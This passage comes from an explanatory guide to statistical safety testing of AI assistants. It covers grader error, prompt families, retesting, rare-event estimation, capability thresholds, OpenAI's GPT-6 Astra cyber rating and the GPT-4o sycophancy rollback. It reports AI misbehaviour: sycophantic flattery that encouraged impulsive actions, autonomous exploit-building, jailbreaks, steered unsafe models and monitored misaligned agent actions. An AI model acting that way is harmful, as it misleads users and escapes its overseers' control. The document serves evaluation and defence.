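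Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on the test. For a failure rate of 0.5%, their formula implies that the grader must be right about 99.5% of the time on both safe and unsafe replies, even with an unlimited supply of replies to grade, so its errors must be about as rare as the failures it counts. They checked seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

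Having people check only the flagged replies takes less work. It removes false alarms, but it still leaves out the unsafe replies that the grader misses. If the grader catches 80% of unsafe replies, a true rate of 0.5% produces confirmed failures at a rate of 0.4%, so mode C would need 748 clean tests instead of 598. If it catches only 20%, mode C would need 2,995. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similarly weak grader, which monitored agents that carry out transactions for customers and caught about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% from such a grader sets no limit on the true rate unless people have labelled some replies independently.

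The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on the test as on the calibration set. The share of unsafe replies can differ between the two, so the team can fill the calibration set with known failures. But if those failures are more blatant than the ones in the test, the estimated catch rate will be too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is barely better than guessing, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

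### Prompts that resemble one another

The formula for clean tests treats every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Testers often write one prompt and then produce variations on it, and an assistant that handles the first version safely will probably handle the others too. Kaur uses a standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If the pharmacy's 600 prompts for mode C were 60 families of ten, with ρ at 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample size about 316. The upper bound would rise to roughly 0.9%, and mode C would no longer pass. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model of the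 families themselves. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) popularised another adjustment, clustered standard errors, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it too gives unreliable intervals on small test sets.

Asking the same prompt many times creates the most extreme families. Suppose that 1% of mode C prompts get an unsafe reply half the time and the rest never do, so the overall rate is 0.5%. If the team tests six prompts 100 times each, there is a 94% chance that none of the six is in that 1%, in which case all 600 replies will be safe. If it tests 600 different prompts once each, it should expect three unsafe replies. Testing a new prompt nearly always improves an estimate of the average rate more than repeating an old one.

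Repeats are useful for a different purpose, finding prompts that fail only some of the time. If a prompt gets an unsafe reply on one attempt in ten, a single try will miss the problem 90% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a conventional test, with three replies to each of about 90 prompts, with a test that sampled the same prompts many more times. Models with similar scores on the first test could have substantially different failure rates on the second. The second test also used higher temperatures (settings that make replies more random), so repetition may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the pharmacy should test its assistant at the temperature it will use with customers.

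A team that tests each prompt more than once has to report what it counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

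### Several targets at once

With 20 failure modes, each tested at 95% confidence, a system that just misses every target has about a 64% chance of passing at least one test by luck. The team doesn't need to correct for this if it launches only when every mode passes, because a system that misses any target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that target. But this rule can block a good system. If a system has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all of them is about 51% with three tests and 1% with 20. The way to improve those odds is to run longer tests rather than loosen the targets.

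A correction is necessary if each pass has its own consequence, for example if the pharmacy switches on whichever features pass. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the permitted error for each falls from 5% to 0.25%, and mode C would need 1,196 trials without a failure, twice as many as before. Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and is often less strict. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that Bonferroni's correction for 40 comparisons between models multiplies the required sample by about 2.11, so the required sample grows slowly with the number of comparisons.

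The count has to include every test the team ran, even those it leaves out of its report. When the team tests for faults nobody has seen yet, it doesn't know how many there are and has to assume a maximum. Williams and colleagues assumed at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour, so their 0.5% chance of missing each one keeps the total chance of missing any to at most 5%.

### Retesting until the system passes

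Suppose that mode C's true rate is exactly 0.5% and the team keeps testing with 598 new prompts until a test produces no failures. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 40%. An honest team faces the same odds if, after each failed test, it finds a small fault, makes a change that has no effect and tests again.

Extending a test is a milder version of the problem. After its one failure in 1,200, the pharmacy's team could run another 700 dosing questions and declare a pass if none failed, since 1 failure in 1,900 gives a bound just below 0.25%. But the team would have stopped at 1,200 if there had been no failures, so an assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 0.25% would have two chances to pass, and would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The team could have planned both stages in advance and split the 5% equally between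 them. It would then have needed no failures in 1,474 prompts, or at most one in about 2,230 in total. Because it made no such plan, it should run a new test of at least 1,900 prompts and leave out the old result when deciding whether mode B passes.

Other methods let a team check the results as often as it likes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on e-values, which work like a running score. A simple version for mode C starts at 1. The team multiplies the score by 0.999/0.995 after each safe reply and by 0.001/0.005 after each failure. These ratios compare how likely each reply would be from an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time and from one that fails 0.5% of the time. The assistant passes if the score ever reaches 20. If its true failure rate is 0.5% or more, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, no matter when the team checks or stops. Being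 able to stop at any time requires some extra tests, because the score takes 747 clean replies to reach 20 and each failure adds about 400 more. The assistant must stay the same throughout, so the team resets the score to 1 after any fix.

Bayesian methods also let testers decide when to stop as results come in. As *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains, this is because the conclusions depend on the data and the starting assumptions, not on the reason for stopping. The conclusions become unreliable if the model changes during the test or the testers choose new prompts in response to earlier results. Bayesian methods also don't automatically limit how often a bad system passes, so a team that wants such a limit has to check it separately.

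### Testing for "no worse than the last model"

When a team replaces a model, it often requires only that the new one be no worse. A common mistake is to approve the new model because a test found no statistically significant increase in failures. A small test will rarely find one, even when the new model is much worse.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team chooses a margin, the largest worsening it would accept, and approves the new model only if the confidence bound rules out anything larger. The new model must also meet its own target. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares the two rules for a new model that is truly worse by 0.20 on some score, with a margin of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. A team would approve this model about 56% of the time under the rule based on detectable harm, and less than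 0.1% of the time under the non-inferiority rule.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) advises fixing the margin before seeing the data, as regulators require in medical trials, and basing it on the smallest difference that matters in practice. The pharmacy can work out that difference from its budget. Customers ask roughly 40,000 dosing questions a month, so a margin of 0.05 percentage points would permit about 20 extra wrong doses a month.

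Comparing two models takes more data than testing one against a fixed target because both models' results are uncertain. If the old and new assistants both insult 5% of complaining customers, the team needs about 5,900 prompts per version for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of one percentage point. Running both versions on the same prompts usually reduces this number. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model, and that a test with 520 prompts has only a 23% chance.

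Small mistakes in these comparisons add up over many releases. In an experiment in *TAME* (2026), a language model repeatedly edited the instructions given to another copy of itself. When the experimenters accepted any edit that scored higher, 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no real gain, and in 7 of 10 runs performance at some point fell noticeably below an earlier version's. When they required an improvement of at least one standard error, none of the 10 runs had such a drop.

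### Tuning on the test set

All these methods assume that the team hasn't already used the test prompts to improve the system. Suppose the team writes 20 versions of the assistant's instructions, all with a true failure rate of 2%, and tries each on 600 prompts. The versions will fail 12 times on average, but the best will typically fail only about six times. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the reported failure rate will be about half the true rate. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses this "winner's curse" by freezing the shortlist of candidates once tuning ends and using a separate pool of prompts for the reported result. Fixing individual failures and retesting on the same prompts also makes the system look safer than it is, which is why the pharmacy's retest needed new prompts.

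*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that researchers commonly tune a model and report its final score on the same data, partly because the official test answers are often secret. This may distort scores less than it seems, as *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that studies of reused benchmarks often find less overfitting than the theoretical worst case. However, those studies mostly concern general ability, where a score one percentage point too high makes little difference, while for mode C an error of that size is twice the target.

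New prompts are expensive when clinicians have to write them, so a team will want to reuse its test set. To make reuse safe, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes telling the people improving the system only whether each version passed, not its score or which prompts it failed, and dividing the permitted error among all the sequences of passes and failures that could occur. The pharmacy could run its assurance tests this way, with someone outside the team recording every use of the prompts and replacing them once the permitted error is used up.

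## Severe harms too rare to measure as a failure rate

Suppose the invented pharmacy's assistant has a fourth fault. Once in 10 million conversations, it gives someone workable help in poisoning a large number of people. A test on a million representative conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing this fault. By the rule of three, the team would need about 30 million conversations without the fault, or two and a half years of traffic, to show that the true rate is below one in 10 million.

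The team can't ignore the fault just because it is rare. If each failure led to 100 deaths, and management gave each death a weight of 1,000,000, the expected harm would be 10 million units a month. That is about 45 times the combined harm from insults, wrong doses and unsafe replies to suicidal users, even with the steepest weights used earlier.

Large developers face the same limit. OpenAI simulated 50,319 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to GPT-6 Astra, and found no misaligned actions at severity level 4. Even if the grader missed no such actions, that result is compatible with a true rate of about one in 17,000 tasks.

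### People who search for the failure

Past traffic is an even worse guide to this fault than to everyday misuse, because last year's logs may not contain any attempts to plan a poisoning.

Someone trying to get a harmful answer can reword the request until it works. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer roughly once in a million tries, but 19% of the time for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

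Repeating a request can also produce a harmful answer. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With randomness on and 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The true figure may be lower, because an automatic grader judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm for about 63% of requests. Even so, a single safe answer is weak evidence that a user who keeps trying will never get a harmful one.

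### Oversampling risky cases

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. Testers include a larger share of risky cases than occurs in real use. To correct for this, they weight each failure by the case's share of real use divided by its share of the test.

Suppose 1% of the invented pharmacy's dosing questions concern newborns. The team tests 10,000 questions, half of them about newborns, and finds 50 failures, all on newborn questions. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 0.01%. In an ordinary random sample of 10,000 questions, the team would expect one failure.

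The method can produce a badly wrong estimate if testers misjudge where the failures are. A single failure among the other 5,000 questions would have a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and triple the estimate.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, automated the search for risky cases. They used school maths problems in which they could change the names and numbers. On one type of problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their algorithm tests the model on random problems, then in the next round samples more problems like the ones the model got wrong. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling to get equally precise results.

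That saving matters because ordinary sampling takes so many tests. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million tests, and that the same precision at one in 10 million would take a billion. But a round with no failures gives their algorithm no information, and they left out combinations of problem and model that produced too few failures. Maths problems also have answers that a computer can check, and testers can list every version of the question, but neither is true of requests for help with a poisoning.

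Testers can also oversample harmful answers to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards harmful answers. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a pharmacy that rents a model over the internet couldn't use it.

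Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while limiting how far it could drift from the original. They tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events that depended on particular tokens (words or parts of words) appearing in the output and had probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019, and the other model tested has only 2.6 billion parameters.

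An altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a method that blends a model with a second one, and a comment on the post gives an example. Suppose the original model's usual insult is "buffoon" and the second model's is "numbskull". As testers blend in more of the second model, only "numbskull" becomes more common. Extrapolating from the blends could then give a rate of one insult in a million for the original model, even if it produces "buffoon" far more often.

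The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. It pauses partway through a batch of replies and shifts computation to the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare event. Searching for dangerous prompts is less reliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest events such a search often finds nothing, so the estimate is zero. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues more generally that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and favours methods that can estimate the risk without finding a dangerous input.

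### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper led by Anthropic, use a small test to forecast what will happen in a much larger deployment. They begin with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour on one try. A prompt that has never failed in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The method has four steps:

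1. Collect a few hundred prompts of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
3. Take the ten riskiest prompts and fit a line that relates their probabilities to how rare such risky prompts are.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after launch.

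The line is straight only after each prompt's elicitation probability, p, is converted to a score of −log(−log p). The logarithm of the share of prompts with at least a given score then falls linearly as that score rises. This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the method's assumption, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third. The forecast failure rate is then about one in 460 tries for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

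The earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure also works when each of n prompts has its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a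 simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would produce failures in more than half of the sampled answers.

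The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers learn from each refusal. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses the same method and finds that it usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer error. But it can predict too few when the test set misses a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures, such as one that uses a new attack technique.

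Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities and extreme value theory to forecast the worst case. They predicted the risk in 70% of their 7,725 reworded requests from the other 30%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because the predicted group was little more than twice as large as the group used to predict it, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

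For the invented pharmacy, extrapolation could give early warning that wrong doses for newborns will appear after launch. Jones and colleagues tried the method on deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test, so the pharmacy would need about 10,000 representative prompts to cover 10 million conversations. Extrapolation is less suitable for the poisoning fault, because nobody can write a representative sample of requests from future poisoners.

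### Capability thresholds

For catastrophic misuse, developers mostly ask what a model can do rather than how often it does it. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter how many people ask or how they word the request, but once it can, safety depends on the safeguards.

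A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be released if the required safeguards are in place, whereas a system that misses its launch target isn't ready for release. Using a threshold also doesn't require estimating how many people will attempt an attack. But tests can underestimate a model's ability, because a user with better tools or more time may get more out of it than the testers did.

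*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The most common thresholds concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The wording for weapons shows how much they differ:

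| Developer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI (High) | The model meaningfully helps novices to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI |
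| Microsoft (High) | The model meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or someone of medium skill with a known one |

One model could cross some of these thresholds and not others. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a limit on risk, because expected harm includes how likely an attack is. The other three describe who gets help and with what. None of the four defines its key term ("significantly", "meaningfully" or "severe") with a number. The EU's code of practice similarly requires developers to define risk tiers by capability and makes risk estimates optional.

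### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two thresholds. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so it also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
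- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Before reaching a final answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, isolated the test environments and began to monitor every use in which the model could act on its own. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given to any model. The company released Astra two days later.

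The evidence came from standard tests and from attacks on real software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On that version, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

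In the most direct test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

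Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's cautious reading seems right, although someone could reasonably argue that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI's tests give only a lower limit on what Astra can do, and underrating the model would be much worse than a few weeks' delay.

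OpenAI decided that the safeguards had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions that Astra might take without permission. The main measures were:

- **Refusals.** OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its rules. It refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Filters and account controls.** Classifiers check conversations and block dangerous answers. Accounts that seem risky get a stricter version of the rules.
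- **Restricted access.** Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, with vetted defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- **Control of the model itself.** OpenAI trained Astra to stay within its instructions and added monitoring that can stop a task.
- **Security.** OpenAI encrypted copies of the model and tightened the isolation of its research networks.

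A refusal rate of 91.5% would be far too low if refusals were the only protection, since a determined attacker could try again. Restricting access probably matters more. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. OpenAI also tested the safeguards together. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which it says it has addressed.

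After a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The system card lists such harms, including an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It doesn't give the probability of either, or the highest probability OpenAI would accept.

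### Risk thresholds in other industries

Koessler and colleagues discuss how companies could state such a limit directly as a risk threshold, the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. The simplest version limits expected harm, defined here as the probability of an event times the number of people it would harm.

Regulators usually set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, so that a small chance of a disaster doesn't count the same as a steady number of single deaths. US aviation limits the rate of catastrophic failures per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between limits like these, many industries require companies to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate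 to the benefit.

One argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold might concern an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also let a company compare dangers. If it set each capability threshold separately, it could unknowingly accept 100 times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. Like the pharmacy's budgets, a limit set in advance is also harder to loosen once the results are in.

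The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. An aircraft maker can test parts and study millions of flights, but no comparable record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks. Even with good estimates, people would disagree about where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

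They therefore propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable. It would then map the steps by which a model could lead to a disaster, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down.

Suppose a company will accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance each year that its model leads to an attack killing 1,000 people. It estimates that ten groups a year would try to use the model for this, and that its safeguards would stop nine of them. The model's help must then raise the remaining group's chance of success by no more than one in 10,000. If 100 groups try and the safeguards stop 90, the limit for each remaining group falls to one in 100,000.

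No trial with volunteers could detect such a small increase. The company would have to set the capability threshold at an ability that it can test and that an attacker would probably need, such as guiding a novice through a difficult laboratory step. The calculation still helps, because the company has to write down its assumptions about attackers and safeguards, and outsiders can challenge them. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps of an attack, so that no one person produces the final number and wishful estimates are less likely. They also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set these limits.

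The invented pharmacy has neither the data nor the expertise for this kind of analysis. It can choose a model whose maker has tested for dangerous capabilities, keep that maker's safeguards switched on, and restrict its assistant to pharmacy business. It should also withhold any tool that could turn a bad answer into a disaster, such as one for ordering large quantities of a poison. The pharmacy can take these measures without knowing whether the fault occurs once in 10 million conversations or once in a billion.

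## Making the go/no-go decision and checking it after launch

The fictional pharmacy's assistant has passed its test for unsafe replies to suicidal users (mode C), and its rate of insults (mode A) was far below the target. Testing hasn't yet shown that it meets the target for wrong doses (mode B). Somebody now has to make the go/no-go decision, the formal choice to release the assistant, release it with conditions or hold it back.

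### The launch review

*Responsible AI for Generative Models* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023) describes how Google reviewed projects against its AI principles at the time. Reviewers gathered information, consulted experts and looked at earlier decisions. They considered the scale, severity and likelihood of the harms, and how far the team could reduce them. The team then adjusted its approach, and difficult cases went to a higher level. A final decision could become a precedent.

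At the invented pharmacy, the product manager explains what the assistant is for and what the consequences of a delay would be. The people who ran the assurance tests present the results themselves, because a product manager who summarises them may play down the bad ones. The owner of each harm budget can veto the launch, so the chief pharmacist, who owns the budget for wrong doses, can block it on those grounds. The chief executive owns the budget for mode C but also answers for the company's revenue, so an outside crisis clinician can also veto the launch over mode C. Only the board can overrule a veto, and it has to do so in writing. If the reviewers can't agree by the launch date, the assistant stays offline.

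For each failure mode, the reviewers need the target, the number of prompts and failures, the upper confidence bound, the over-refusal rate and the name of whoever graded the replies. They also need a list of every change to the assistant since the test, because a late change can make the results outdated.

### When the system misses a target

AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* recommends assigning a strategy to each criterion the system fails to meet. The team should document any limitations and uncertainties it can't fully address. Stakeholders then reassess whether the business objectives support a release, given the remaining risk. Handling the criteria one by one makes the team less likely to accept a bad result on doses because the result on insults was good.

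The main strategies, applied to wrong doses, are:

| Strategy | What the pharmacy would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Improve the assistant and retest it on new questions | Takes time and may create new faults |
| Restrict the feature | Pass dosing questions to a pharmacist | Customers wait longer, and some questions will slip through |
| Launch to fewer users | Offer the assistant to 10% of customers | Those customers face the same risk |
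| Accept the risk in writing | Launch to everyone under a signed exception | Customers bear more risk than management said it would accept |
| Hold back | Keep the staffed service | Nobody gets the benefits of the assistant |

Because the result for wrong doses was undecided, the team can also run a longer test.

A written exception should state the expected harm in terms the signer can picture. If the assistant's true rate of wrong doses were at the upper bound of 0.40%, a full launch would produce about 160 wrong doses a month, 60 more than the budget allows. By the pharmacist's earlier estimate, those 60 would cause two or three treatable injuries a month and a hospital stay roughly every seven weeks. The exception should also list the extra safeguards and set an end date, after which it lapses unless someone signs it again.

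### Releasing in stages

Meier-Hellstern's slides describe a release in stages, first to the development team, then to other employees, then to trusted outside testers, then through a controlled introduction, and finally to everyone. Google accepted higher risks with trusted users and hoped to find and fix problems before they reached the public.

A staged release works best when the early users know they are testing something and can cope with its mistakes. A random 10% of a pharmacy's customers, for example, haven't agreed to be testers.

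An early release stage can also test for over-refusal. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. *GPT-5.6*, thezvi's blog review of the model's system card, quotes the company's aim of finding out whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work. Only users approved by the White House had access then, so their requests were probably unrepresentative of the public's.

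For the most capable models, the first stage is use inside the company. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass new alignment tests and then restricted its use for an initial period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent.

A stage also has to be large enough to reveal the failures. At 10% of traffic, the invented pharmacy's assistant would receive about 4,000 dosing questions a month, but at 1% it would receive only 400. If it just met its target of 0.25%, it would get about one of those 400 wrong, so a month with no wrong doses would prove very little.

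### The pharmacy's decision

A launch to 10% of customers raises the permitted rate of wrong doses to 2.5% but doesn't make the assistant safer for any customer who uses it. Even if the error rate is at its upper bound of 0.40%, the assistant would get about 16 of the 4,000 monthly dosing questions wrong, well within the budget of 100. The same calculation would justify a launch to about 60% of customers.

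The reviewers should therefore compare each customer's risk from using the assistant with the risk from asking the pharmacy's staff, who get about 0.375% of dosing questions wrong. The assistant's measured error rate is much lower, at 0.083%, but its upper bound is slightly higher than the staff's rate. If the measured rate is right, holding the assistant back does harm, because staff would give about 15 wrong doses in answering those 4,000 questions and the assistant would give about three. However, the measured rate depends on a single failure, and the staff's rate may be higher partly because customers ask them harder questions.

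The go/no-go decision also depends on the effort and risk of gathering more evidence. The 1,900-question test planned earlier would give the assistant only about a 53% chance of passing, even if its true failure rate is 0.083%. A 4,000-question test that permits up to four failures would raise this to about 76%. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each reply, the longer test takes about 133 hours, or less than two weeks for two people. It seems clearly better than launching first, which would take a month to provide as many questions and would expose customers to any mistakes.

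A small launch is better justified for mode C. The assistant met the 0.5% target but hasn't shown that it can meet the stricter 0.17% target required by the experts' highest estimate of the trigger share. With 10% of traffic, it would give only about 1.5 unsafe replies a month, within the budget of five, even if the trigger share equaled that estimate and the failure rate equaled its upper bound. If the trigger share is 0.1%, the first month would include about 100 trigger conversations, enough to estimate the share to within roughly 20% if the team finds nearly all of them. The reviewers should also ask how often staff reply unsafely to suicidal customers, which the pharmacy has never measured.

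The reviewers decide to release the assistant with conditions. After a short retest for insults, the pharmacy will offer it to a random 10% of customers and pass dosing questions to a pharmacist. Meanwhile, the team will run the 4,000-question test, and the assistant may answer dosing questions only if it passes. The approval expires after three months.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it accepted a small predicted increase in one kind of failure. OpenAI had replayed past ChatGPT conversations through both Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% of GPT-5.5's replies to 0.07% of Sol's, while disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI found no other significant changes in the categories it forecast.

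To judge which changes were probably real, it used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the two models' total failures at least as unevenly if both models were equally likely to fail. Suppose each model wrote 100,000 replies, with 50 violations from one and 70 from the other. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, or about 25% of the time with half as many replies and violations.

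OpenAI called a change significant if this probability was below 10%, a looser standard than the usual 5%. It also didn't correct for testing several categories. If ten categories hadn't really changed, the chance that at least one would look significant could be up to 65%. A loose test is suitable for finding problems, since a false alarm only leads to some extra checking. It gives weaker evidence of an improvement, such as the fall in disallowed replies about mental health.

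OpenAI accepted the increase in sexual content because the absolute rate was low and the model met its "safety bar" in this area. It gave no value for the bar, so readers can't tell whether a rate of 0.1% would also have passed. The increase is 200,000 extra violations in every billion replies. How much that matters depends on what the replies contain and who reads them. The blogger thezvi thought more sexual output was probably an improvement, on the margin. OpenAI's decision may well have been right, but a dated numerical limit would have let readers check that the company chose it before seeing the forecast.

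### When users like a worse model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the launch review. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

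Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. User approval therefore contributed to both the sycophancy and the decision to release the model. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, which is a good reason to test the final combination.

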